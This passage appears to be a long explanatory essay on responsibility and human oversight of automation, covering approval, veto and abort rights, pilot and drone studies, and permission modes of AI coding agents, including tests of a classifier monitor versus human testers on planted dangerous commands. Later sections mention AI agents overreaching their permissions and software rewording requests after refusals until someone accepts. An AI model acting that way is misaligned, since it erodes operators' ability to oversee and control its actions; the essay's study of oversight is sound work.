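└─ proposes one → Operator
                  ├─ declines or doesn't answer → files lost
                  └─ accepts → files safe
```

This case has the same structure as Beach's tree, with the software in place of the Board. The operator isn't counterfactually responsible for the loss, because she never got a choice. The software isn't either, because the operator might have declined a copy if it had proposed one. But the software could have guaranteed from the start that there would be no copy, and its failure to propose one removed the last possibility of one, so it saw to the loss.

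Rights to approve, veto or abort don't protect against this kind of failure, because they only let an operator respond to what the machine proposes or does. She can block a harmful deletion but can't start a copy that the software hasn't proposed. The company can fix this by letting her start a copy herself. The tree then has a second decision point for her, after the software proposes nothing, and she can guarantee from the start that the files are safe. If she doesn't use that power and the files are lost, she is counterfactually responsible.

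Shi's definitions don't distinguish between acting and failing to act. "Doesn't answer" is a branch of the tree like any other, so an operator who lets a veto window run out counts as having made a choice. That is reasonable if she saw the message and had time to consider it. Otherwise, the tree is inaccurate, because it includes a choice she never really had.

### Three results about the definitions

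**Neither kind of responsibility can be defined in terms of the other.** Beach's case shows that each can occur without the other. Shi proves the stronger result that no combination of statements about one kind, however complicated, is equivalent to a statement about the other.

In the easier half of the proof, Shi draws a tree with three agents and four outcomes, in which some statement *p* is true at two outcomes and false at the other two. No agent can guarantee at the root that *p* will be true, or that it will be false, so no agent ever sees to either. Any description of the outcomes built from *p*, "not", "and" and "sees to it" therefore picks out one of four sets: the outcomes where *p* is true, those where it is false, all of them or none of them. But one agent is counterfactually responsible for *p* at exactly one outcome, and no such description picks out that outcome alone. The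 other half is harder because Shi needs longer and longer trees to rule out longer and longer descriptions.

The result depends on agents taking turns. *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* shows that when everyone acts at once, counterfactual responsibility can be defined in terms of seeing to it, but not the reverse. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it happened and she saw to it that she did not see to its prevention. In other words, she had an action that would have ruled the outcome out and chose a different one. Operators and machines usually take turns, so an assessor has to check for each kind of responsibility separately.

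If a result in a two-agent tree could have failed to happen but does happen, at least one of the agents is responsible for it, either because they are counterfactually responsible or because they saw to it.

The proof starts from the fact that, at any point in a two-agent tree, if one agent can't guarantee a result, the other can guarantee its opposite. This is true at the outcomes, where no choices remain. At an earlier point, suppose the agents are Ann and Bob, and Ann can't guarantee the result. If it is her turn, none of her branches leads to a point where she could guarantee it, so Bob can guarantee the opposite whichever branch she takes. If it is Bob's turn, at least one of his branches leads to a point where she can't guarantee it, and he can guarantee the opposite by taking that branch.

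If the result has happened, someone, say Ann, made the choice that made it inevitable. If Ann could guarantee the result at every point along the path, she saw to it. If there was a point where she couldn't, Bob could have guaranteed the opposite at that point, so he is counterfactually responsible, and there is no responsibility gap in either case.

This is only partly reassuring for a company with one operator and one machine, because the responsible agent may be the machine, as it was when nobody copied the files. Gaps can appear once a third agent joins, and Shi points out that the fact about Ann and Bob no longer holds when agents don't know everything that has happened.

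**Checking a tree is fast if someone has written it out.** Shi shows that the time is at most proportional to the length of the statement times the number of points in the tree, including outcomes. The backward procedure visits each point once, and each "not", "and" or claim of responsibility in the statement requires a fixed number of passes through the tree.

Claims of responsibility can be nested. For example, if the Governor refuses clemency, the Board is counterfactually responsible for the Governor's counterfactual responsibility, because it could have denied the petition and spared him the choice. Similarly, a manager might be responsible for putting an operator in a position to be blamed.

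The size of the tree is a more serious obstacle than the length of the statement. Each database tree has only five points, and anyone can check it by hand. But if a process always involves 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row, the tree has about two million points, and each further decision roughly doubles that number. A company might instead describe such a process with a compact set of rules, but Jiang and Naumov prove that checking whether the process has a gap in counterfactual responsibility is then very hard in general. The problem is Π₃-complete, which most computer scientists would take to mean that no method is fast in every case. An assessor investigating one harm can usually avoid this difficulty by drawing only the choices that could have affected that harm.

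## Testing whether the operator knew enough and had time

Working backwards through a tree shows whether an operator had a move that would have worked, but not whether she knew which move that was or could have made it in time.

### Situations the operator can't tell apart

Two candidates for a seat on Northumberland County Council drew straws in 2017 after a tied vote. In Naumov and Tao's example, Alice holds out straws to Bob. Suppose the draw decides such a seat, and Bob wins it if he pulls the long straw.

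```
Alice
├─ puts the long straw on the left → Bob
│                                    ├─ pulls left → Bob wins
│                                    └─ pulls right → Alice wins
└─ puts it on the right → Bob
                          ├─ pulls left → Alice wins
                          └─ pulls right → Bob wins
```

Each of Bob's two decision points has a branch on which he wins, so the ordinary procedure marks both points and wrongly counts him as responsible if he loses.

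Logicians call Bob's two points *indistinguishable* because everything he can observe is the same at both. A strategy is *uniform* if it prescribes the same move at any two points the agent can't tell apart. Bob would win every time with the strategy "pull left if the long straw is on the left, otherwise pull right", but this strategy isn't uniform. *Uniform Strategies* (2012) explains that a player with imperfect information can't follow a non-uniform strategy.

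Uniformity alone isn't enough. "Always pull left" is uniform, and it wins if the long straw happens to be on the left. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) distinguishes between having a uniform strategy that works, knowing that some strategy works, and knowing that a particular strategy works. Bob always has a uniform strategy that works, and he knows that he has one. But he doesn't know which one, so it would be unfair to blame him for losing.

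The backward procedure needs a stricter rule for the points where the agent under assessment chooses. An assessor should mark such a point only if a single move leads to something marked both from there and from every other point the agent can't tell apart from it. Under this rule, neither of Bob's points gets a mark for winning. Naumov and Tao call an agent *epistemically responsible* for an outcome if it happened and the agent was, at some point on the way, at a point marked for the opposite outcome. (They also mark a point if every move there leads to something marked, because an agent who can't go wrong doesn't need to know where she is. This matters only for agents who forget what they once knew.)

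Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, apply the same idea to a road accident. A self-driving truck with failed brakes is approaching an intersection, and the driver of a car can see its flashing lights but can't judge its exact speed. She can avoid a collision by slowing down if the truck is going fast, or by speeding up if it is going slowly. She slows down, but the truck is going slowly, and they collide. She knew that one of the two moves would work, but she isn't to blame because she didn't know which. If her car had been a self-driving one that received the truck's speed by radio, it would have had the information it needed to speed up.

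Under their definition, an agent is to blame for an outcome if it happened and the agent had a move that would have prevented it in every situation the agent couldn't tell apart from the real one. The agent must know before acting that the move would work, but doesn't need to learn afterward whether the outcome happened. A murderer is to blame for a death even if he never learns that the victim died.

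The waterworks operator whose screen shows only "dose change 14" is in much the same position as the driver if some dose changes are necessary. Accepting this one might poison the town, and refusing it might leave bacteria in the water.

People can cause a harm without knowing enough to prevent it. Baier and colleagues describe a firing squad of ten marksmen who know that exactly one rifle holds a live bullet, but not whose. The man with the live bullet is *causally* responsible for the prisoner's death, because the prisoner would have lived if that man had not fired. But he isn't *strategically* responsible on his own, because he couldn't have known that he had the live bullet. Only the ten men together knew a sure way to prevent the death, which was for nobody to fire.

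Sometimes another person has the knowledge that the operator lacks. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019) studies blame for someone who knew how another person could have prevented a harm. Its example is Poddar's killing of Tatiana. Her parents could have taken her on a long vacation, but they didn't know when she would be in danger. The university knew that Poddar was at the peak of his depression and could estimate when the danger would come, so it knew how her parents could protect her. An engineer is in a similar position to the university if they know that the access logs leave out the sales team's visits but say nothing as they watch the operator approve the deletion of the sales database.

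### The operator who refuses everything

Naumov and Tao also consider a version of the straws example in which Bob can give up the seat instead of pulling. Giving up has the same result wherever the long straw is, so Bob now knows how to make sure Alice wins, though he still doesn't know how to win himself.

An approval right gives every operator a move like Bob's. Suppose the company's software agent sometimes proposes to delete a database that nobody uses and sometimes one that the sales team needs, and the two requests look identical on the operator's screen. She has four strategies on paper:

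| Strategy | Can she follow it with this screen? | Needed database | Unused database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every request | Yes | Goes | Goes |
| Decline every request | Yes | Stays | Stays |
| Decline only if the sales team needs the database | No | Stays | Goes |
| Accept only if the sales team needs the database | No | Goes | Stays |

Declining every request is a uniform strategy, and it never loses a needed database. The operator therefore passes the test for knowledge, and if she accepts a request and the sales data disappear, she is epistemically responsible. She would also pass if the request were in a language she couldn't read, because refusing everything requires no judgment, so the test can't be used to distinguish a good approval screen from a useless one.

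This result is sometimes right. If an action is rare and could be catastrophic, an operator who doesn't understand the request should usually refuse it, and "I couldn't tell" is a poor excuse for approving it. But an operator whose job is to clear 200 deletions a day can't do that job if she refuses them all. "Refuse everything" would be bad advice for her, so by van Inwagen's argument, her ability to follow it does little to show that the loss is her fault.

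The verdict should depend on what the screen shows the operator. An assessor should therefore ask whether she can keep the needed databases *and* let the deletion of unused ones proceed, not just whether she can avoid harm. Only the third strategy in the table does both, and she can't follow it with the present screen. If the company adds a reliable line showing when the sales team last used the database, she can tell the two kinds of request apart, and the third strategy becomes uniform.

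*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes the same distinction for software gates that check an AI agent's actions before they run. A gate is *sound* if it never lets a forbidden sequence of actions through, *transparent* if it never blocks or alters a permitted one, and *effective* if it is both. A gate that blocks everything is sound but not transparent. Ray warns that such a useless gate can still receive a statistical safety certificate.

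Requiring an operator never to block a harmless action or miss a violation would be too strict. Ray uses a classical result from statistics to show that the information an operator has sets a minimum rate of false blocks for each rate of missed violations. If the screen gives no information about whether a database is needed, an operator who wants to stop 90 percent of the harmful deletions has to refuse 90 percent of the harmless ones too. She can improve on that only with better information. An employer who gives her such a screen and then blames her for both kinds of mistake is asking for something impossible.

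A realistic version of the test therefore sets two maximum error rates. For example, the company might want the operator to miss at most one harmful deletion in 100 and refuse at most one harmless deletion in 20. The assessor then has to measure real people's performance, as well as use mathematics, to judge whether a person could meet both requirements with the information on the screen. Ray's limit applies to a single decision whose circumstances don't depend on the gate. If the software rewords a request after each refusal until somebody accepts it, the error rates from a one-off trial may no longer hold.

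Cao and Naumov (2019), in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, offer a different way to discount blanket refusal, based on the cost of prevention. An agent is blameable to degree *s* if the outcome happened and the agent could have prevented it at a cost of no more than *s*. The higher the cost of prevention, the less a person is to blame for failing to prevent the outcome. Their example is Little Yueyue, a two-year-old girl run over by a van in Foshan, China, in 2011. Eighteen people passed by without helping, and some commentators defended them on the grounds that helpers risked having to pay the medical bill. In the paper's simplified version, helping costs a passer-by 1,000 yuan.

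How much an operator would lose by refusing matters because a single refusal often involves little loss. If she had doubts about one request and could have declined it without loss, she has little excuse for accepting it, even if she couldn't have declined all 200. But Cao and Naumov count only the agent's own losses, and most of the loss from blocked work falls on the company and its customers. Their measure is therefore safer to use alongside the two limits than in place of them.

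### When nobody sees the notice

An operator who misses a notice can't distinguish her situation from one in which the software issued none. A uniform strategy must prescribe the same move in both situations, which in practice is to do nothing. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (2023) builds on an earlier logical model in which inattentive agents believe that nothing is happening. This describes an operator on the phone fairly well.

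A missed notice has the same effect as a lost message, so a harmful deletion goes through under veto but not under approval. For an action that somebody needs, such as copying the files from a server before the company retires it, the result is reversed:

| Action the operator doesn't notice | Approval right | Veto right |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database the sales team needs | The database stays | The database goes |
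| Copying files from a server about to retire | The files are lost | The files are safe |

Suppose an operator misses one notice in 20. Out of 100 harmful deletions, about five will go through under veto because she never saw the notice, and none will under approval. Out of 100 necessary copies, about five will fail to happen under approval for the same reason, and none will under veto. So whether approval or veto gives her more ability to prevent harm depends on which harm she is supposed to prevent.

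The table assumes that the software proposes the copy. If it doesn't, neither right is any use. Ray proves a related limit for software gates that can only allow or refuse actions. Suppose a policy requires that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, it can't take the money back when no confirmation arrives. If it refuses the payment, it may be blocking one that would have been confirmed. The gate therefore can't enforce the policy without blocking legitimate payments.

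Operators also half-read notices. The 2023 paper on attention extends the earlier model to agents who notice some facts and fill in the rest with a default assumption. For example, the operator might see a request to delete a database, overlook its name, assume it is one of the usual test databases and click "accept". Requiring approval protects the sales data if she misses the request entirely, because nothing is deleted unless she accepts, but it doesn't protect the data if she misreads the request and accepts it.

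### A 60-second window and a 50-second operator

Even an operator who sees the notice and understands it needs time to act. *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (2025) uses a logic that can express whether an agent has a strategy that always reaches a goal within a fixed time, while another condition holds along the way. For the database under veto, the goal is for the system to accept the operator's refusal, the time limit is 60 seconds, and the condition is that no records have gone.

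Suppose the operator takes 10 seconds to notice the message, 5 to read it, 30 to ask the sales team whether it uses the database and 5 to find and press "refuse". She needs 50 seconds, which leaves 10 to spare in the 60-second window. If a colleague distracts her for 20 seconds, she needs 70, and the deletion begins 10 seconds before she can refuse it. Under approval, the same distraction would do no harm because the deletion would not begin until she approved it.

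An operator who may face a 20-second distraction doesn't have preventive ability in the strict sense, even if she succeeds on most days, because the strategy must *always* succeed. Someone judging her after an accident can ask whether anything distracted her that day, but whoever designs the window has to allow for distractions in advance.

Blanket refusal can also mislead an assessor about whether the operator had enough time. An operator who refuses without reading the message or asking anyone needs only 15 seconds, or 35 with the distraction, and the database survives either way. An assessor who times only this response might conclude that a 60-second window is generous. But the operator's job is to find out whether the database is needed and refuse only if it is, and the 20-second distraction leaves her too little time for that. The assessor should therefore measure how long an operator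 needs to reach a sound judgment and act on it.

An exception applies when refusing only postpones the deletion. If the agent can propose it again the next day, the operator can refuse at once, take her time asking the sales team, and accept the second request if nobody objects. She then needs only 15 seconds to protect the databases that are still needed, and the unused ones are deleted a day late.

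An operator with an abort right has much less time to think than one with a veto. If the deletion destroys 2.5 percent of the records each second, an operator who presses "stop" after *t* seconds saves 100 − 2.5*t* percent of them, until none are left at 40 seconds. If she presses it after 15 seconds, without reading or asking, she saves 62.5 percent. If she asks the sales team first and presses it after 50 seconds, she saves none. Under veto, blocking the deletion after the same 50 seconds would have saved every record.

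### Which outcome could she have prevented?

Under abort, the answer depends on her timing as well as on what counts as the loss. The table compares three times, including the case where a 20-second distraction delays her quickest response to 35 seconds:

| When she presses "stop" | Records saved | No loss? | Less than half lost? | Some records saved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 15 seconds | 62.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
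| After 35 seconds | 12.5% | No | No | Yes |
| After 50 seconds | None | No | No | No |

An operator who could have pressed "stop" after 15 seconds but never did is responsible for the loss reaching half the database or more, but not for the fact that some records were lost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat partial rescues the same way. In one of their examples, six people will die if no one pulls a lever. Pulling it can't save the first five, but it reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 20 percent. Someone who doesn't pull it is to blame to some degree for the sixth death, but not for the other five. They argue that failing to take a better action makes a person blameworthy for an outcome only if that action would have made a difference to that outcome.

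A statement of an operator's ability should therefore specify the outcome she can bring about, the time she has and what she can find out in that time. For the abort arrangement, an assessor might write: "The operator can keep the loss below half by pressing 'stop' in under 20 seconds. She cannot prevent all loss, and she cannot find out in that time whether anyone needs the database."

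## Choosing between approval and veto

Approval and veto give an operator the same power if she sees every proposal, understands it and answers in time. But operators miss some proposals and misread others, so a designer choosing between the two needs to know how people behave under each. Most of the direct evidence comes from airline pilots and people supervising simulated drones.

### What pilots prefer

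Researchers asked 206 airline pilots about three strategies for managing cockpit automation: management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. But their preference shifted toward exception when time was short, their workload was high or the task wasn't critical. Software developers seem to weigh similar factors with AI agents. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they adjust their oversight to the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have.

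The pilots' exceptions make sense, because an extra confirmation is a greater burden when a pilot is busy and adds little protection when little can go wrong. But what pilots prefer may differ from what keeps them safe. In the same survey of 206 pilots, 78.2 percent said that automation had surprised them at some point, and many complained that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. Requiring approval doesn't rule out such surprises, because a pilot can approve an action without foreseeing all its effects.

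### Agreeing without noticing the problem

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well approval works by studying 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions about altitude, speed and route. Every descent contained a different conflict, and a pilot who noticed it could refuse the action or step in.

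*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes two kinds of conflict. In a *goal conflict*, the clearance is faulty. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible, like an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the clearance is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected way.

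The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the actions go ahead. They were particularly bad at noticing implementation conflicts, most of all when the automation did more than they expected.

For example, suppose a controller moves an aircraft from its planned runway to the parallel one next to it, and the pilot selects the new runway in the flight management computer. As Olson explains, some of these computers then delete all the altitude limits stored for the approach. Their designers assumed that a new runway probably means landing from the opposite direction, and the computer has no way to confirm this. The controller still expects the aircraft to follow the old limits.

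The pilot checks that the new runway has appeared, and it has. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to look for the particular changes they expect instead of scanning all their instruments. This habit helps them notice when the automation fails to make an expected change, but not when it makes an extra one, such as a change to the altitude limits, because nothing prompts them to look there. The database operator would have the same problem if accepting a deletion also removed the backups and the request didn't mention them.

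Putting the missing information somewhere on a screen may not be enough. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page of the flight computer still missed an error on it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), seems to describe the same experiment with the 757 pilots. It found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation also contributed to missed conflicts. The second finding is harder to explain, because one might expect suspicious pilots to check more carefully, but perhaps suspicion doesn't help much if a pilot doesn't know where to look.

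Automating the steps before an approval can make the approval less informed. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, one system loaded clearances straight into the flight computer and the autopilot's control panel. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them tried to troubleshoot the autopilot, which they assumed was faulty. Entering a clearance by hand takes time, but it apparently made pilots think about the numbers.

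Even manual entry can fail when pilots are rushed. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected change of approach that left them little time to prepare. They had clearance to fly directly to a point called Rozo, but they entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a radio beacon roughly 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned almost all the way around while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realize they were going the wrong way, and the aircraft hit the terrain. The computer was following the crew's own command, so requiring their agreement before it acted would not have protected them.

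The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment could have refused the faulty actions, but they often didn't know anything was wrong, so they didn't meet the knowledge condition for preventive ability. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would deserve blame for the result. The experiment tested only management by consent, so it doesn't show whether a veto would have been better or worse. But a pilot who overlooks a problem in a proposal he has to answer would probably also overlook it in one he can ignore.

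### Comparisons with simulated drones

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, approval and veto among people supervising up to four simulated drones. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that approval produced the best performance, the most trust and the best ratings of situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is going on). However, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) reports that a later study by Ruff's group found no difference, so the finding may not be robust.

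Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment with 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. They gave each of these displays to three people:

- a table of deadlines
- the same information as a colored timeline
- the timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline, with automation that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator used a veto box, which appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand

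Everyone completed an easier session with seven unexpected events and a harder one with 13. The groups' scores didn't differ significantly in the easier session. In the harder one, the group with warnings and suggestions did significantly worse than the other three, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

Cummings and Mitchell's experiment is better evidence against a distracting planning aid than against approval. They treat the display with suggestions as management by consent and conclude, too broadly, that consent performed worst. That display led operators to keep asking for attacks to be postponed, and managing these requests added to their workload. Having to authorize each shot doesn't explain their poor results, because operators with the table or the plain timeline also had to fire the weapons themselves and scored about as well as those with a veto.

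*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer account of the experiment, reports that the veto did best on several measures but that drones under it destroyed more friendly targets. Operators sometimes learned by text message that a target was no longer on the list, and they had to remember this when the veto box appeared. Cummings and Mitchell suspect *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's decision without looking for evidence against it.

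Their evidence for this is thin. The 12 participants destroyed only eight wrong targets in total, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. The people with the plain table also made more of these mistakes than the two middle groups, although they had no automatic firing to rely on. Cummings and Mitchell's advice still seems sensible. They warn against using management by exception to release weapons, where one mistake is very serious, but think it may suit reconnaissance.

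Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, used a larger sample and had every participant try every arrangement. They analyzed data from 41 people, who each supervised four drones during five-minute missions. The drones photographed soldiers, who had to be classified as friendly, enemy or neutral. In three of the arrangements, participants classified the soldiers on their own, with a suggestion from the drone, or by confirming a label that the drone had already selected. In the fourth, the drone filed its label at once, and the participant could change it later. At the end of each mission, participants chose a safe route for a convoy.

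| Arrangement | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | Distress score | People who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 4 of 41 |
| Suggestion | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 | 0 of 41 |
| Approval | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 | 1 of 41 |
| Filed at once, open to correction | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 | 2 of 41 |

Approval and automatic filing both did significantly better than the other two arrangements on accuracy, workload and distress, and didn't differ significantly from each other. Rebensky and colleagues call the fourth arrangement a veto, but each label took effect immediately, with no veto window, so the person's power was closer to reversal.

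People left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected under automatic filing than under any other arrangement. This difference is hard to see in the average accuracy because the drones labeled about 92 percent of targets correctly, so overall accuracy could stay high even if the person corrected nothing. But catching the remaining 8 percent is the main reason for having a person there. Rebensky and colleagues also excluded six people as outliers on measures of trust and distrust, so the experiment may be weak evidence about operators who trust a machine far too much.

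Approval can lead to complacency too. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which operators approved or rejected the plans of simulated combat drones. The plans were usually correct, and operators got used to accepting them, which led to more attacks on things that weren't targets. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve an AI agent's actions one at a time accepted 40 percent of the requests that went beyond what the agent should have done.

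More automation doesn't always save time. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an experiment in which people took longer to plan drones' routes under high automation because they checked the work of an imperfect aid. A veto likewise saves an operator little effort if she examines every action as carefully as she would before approving it. If she examines them less carefully, mistakes get through.

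Recent evidence also suggests that people respond faster to failures if they have more to do beforehand. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found that when people in a simulated air traffic control task had been using a lower degree of automation, they were faster to resolve conflicts the automation had missed. This favors approval, but only indirectly, since degrees of automation can differ in ways other than whether the operator has approval or veto.

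The case for approval over veto as a general rule is weak. The 2002 experiment compared the two most directly, but the follow-up did not reproduce its result. The later experiments changed several things at once or tested something other than a true veto. Their sessions also lasted minutes, whereas real operators may supervise the same system for years. A designer has to combine these findings with an estimate of how serious mistakes would be.

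### A procedure for choosing

Suppose that an operator fails to answer equally often under approval and veto, and that she judges equally well when she does answer. Then only the unanswered proposals matter to the choice. Let *p* be the share of these proposals that are wrong, *W* the cost of carrying out a wrong one and *L* the cost of holding up a right one. On average, an unanswered proposal costs:

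- (1 − *p*) × *L* under approval, because right actions wait
- *p* × *W* under veto, because wrong actions go ahead

Approval is better if *p* × *W* is larger. For example, suppose one in 100 of the storage agent's proposed deletions is wrong, a wrong deletion costs $20,000, and keeping an unused database until the operator returns costs $5. An unanswered proposal then costs $4.95 on average under approval and $200 under veto, so the company should choose approval.

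The calculation is only a starting point, because operators may not answer equally often or judge equally well under both rights. A designer can work through five questions:

1. Can the operator judge the proposal from what she sees? If not, she may approve a harmful action as readily as she would let it pass under veto. The designer should first improve the information or give the decision to someone who has it. Trials should include proposals with unexpected side effects, since the 757 pilots were especially likely to miss those.

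2. What would a wrong action cost, and what would a late one cost? High stakes don't settle the matter, because they can be on either side. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues think management by exception can work for shutting down a reactor that is close to going critical, but consider it dangerous in military command, where the situation is highly uncertain.

3. Can anyone reverse the action? If so, *W* shrinks to the harm done before the reversal plus the cost of reversing, which makes a veto more attractive. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and Rebensky's participants often didn't.

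4. Does the operator have time for a sound judgment before the action has to happen? If she needs 50 seconds and the action can't wait more than 20, approval will make it late, and a veto will let it go ahead before she has finished checking. The costs should then decide the default, and nobody should count on her as a safeguard. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, examine a related dilemma for air traffic controllers who manage exceptions.

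5. How often will the question arise? At 50 seconds each, 200 deletions a day would take the database operator nearly three hours. A veto doesn't reduce that unless she checks less. The company could instead require approval only for the deletions that would be expensive to get wrong and let the agent handle the rest, provided that it can restore them.

The pilots in the survey seem to have considered some of these questions. Time pressure makes delay more harmful, a high workload makes frequent requests harder to handle, and low criticality makes a mistake less harmful. But time pressure made the 757 pilots worse at spotting conflicts. A designer who switches to veto whenever the cockpit gets busy would let unanswered actions through when pilots are least able to check them.

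### Two descents

The procedure can lead to different choices for actions that look much the same from outside. For example, the automation may propose an ordinary descent after receiving a new clearance, or an emergency descent after detecting that the cabin has lost pressure at cruising altitude.

| Question | Descent under a new clearance | Emergency descent |
|---|---|---|
| Can the pilots judge it? | Only if the display shows everything that will change | Usually, from the cabin pressure, while they are alert |
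| Cost of a wrong action | Possibly a conflict with terrain or other traffic | A needless descent, possibly toward other traffic |
| Cost of a late action | Usually a less efficient descent or a new clearance | Possibly the loss of everyone on board |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Often, if the pilots notice in time | Yes, by climbing again |
| Time available | Usually enough to read and check the clearance | Perhaps less than a minute without oxygen |
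| How often does it arise? | Often several times in a flight | Very rarely |
| Better choice | Approval | Veto with a short window |

For the emergency descent, veto is better even if the pressure sensor is unreliable. Suppose nine out of ten warnings are false, so *p* is 0.9. The average harm from an unanswered proposal is 0.9 × *W* under veto and 0.1 × *L* under approval. Veto is therefore better if *L* is more than nine times *W*, and losing the aircraft is clearly more than nine times as bad as a needless descent.

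The pilots' silence also means different things in the two cases. Pilots who don't respond to a pressure warning may have lost consciousness, so their silence is another reason to descend. When they don't respond to a new clearance, they are more likely to be busy, and the automation shouldn't treat their silence as agreement.

A veto lets pilots cancel an emergency action they need. In simulator tests of landings on closely spaced parallel runways, pilots deviated from a collision alerting system's instructions in more than 40 percent of cases, so they avoided collisions less well. The designer of the emergency descent might therefore require a deliberate action to refuse it, such as holding down a button, and display the cabin pressure next to that button.

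If similar actions have different rights, pilots may forget which right applies. Ruff and Calhoun describe experiments in which people assigned tasks to drones and then planned the drones' routes. Participants worked faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. In a follow-up with a heavier workload, participants with mixed levels sometimes acted on a mistaken belief about what the automation was set to do. The two descents are different enough, and emergencies rare enough, that separate rights seem worth the risk. But it would probably be a mistake to require approval for a new altitude and allow only a veto over the new speed that comes with it.

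Pilots, like the operator whose software never proposed copying the server's files, also need a way to act without being prompted. For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues asked nine drone pilots to describe a time they had decided to intervene in automated flight. Three were dealing with a failure that the system hadn't yet reported.

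## Keeping approvals meaningful when there are many

An operator who answers 200 requests a day has the same right to refuse the last one as the first, but she probably won't read it as closely. This decline in scrutiny is usually called approval fatigue. AI coding agents have made it easier to study because they ask for permission so often.

### How coding agents ask for permission

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands, typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. The user chooses a permission mode. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, describes six:

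| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to act |
|---|---|
| Manual | It asks before most edits, commands and network connections |
| Accept edits | It edits files in the project folder freely and asks about most other commands |
| Plan | It explores and writes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user approves |
| Auto | A second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks the riskier actions |
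| Don't ask | The software refuses anything that would have needed the user's answer |
| Bypass | Almost everything runs at once |

Manual mode lets the user approve single actions, and plan mode lets her approve the plan as a whole. In auto mode, the classifier makes most of these decisions. OpenAI's agent Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, which leaves final approval to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found that users of the commercial agents often have to choose between answering request after request and trusting an automated reviewer they can't inspect.

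Many users weaken manual mode themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the agent's command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, and such programs can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

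This has consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both problems.)

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. If 97 percent of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve the same share, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the requests. An experimenter has to plant harmful commands to find out whether users notice them.

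### What 1,053 testers missed

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered.

They stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89 percent of the same ones:

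| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. To stop those six, people would have to review every command the classifier allowed. Testers caught only 5.2 percent of the commands the classifier allowed, where they were most needed, compared with 14.6 percent of those it stopped, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both to recognize.

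The testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, although people who click quickly may also get through more requests, which would make the late results look worse. Fatigue also can't explain why the testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands near the beginning.

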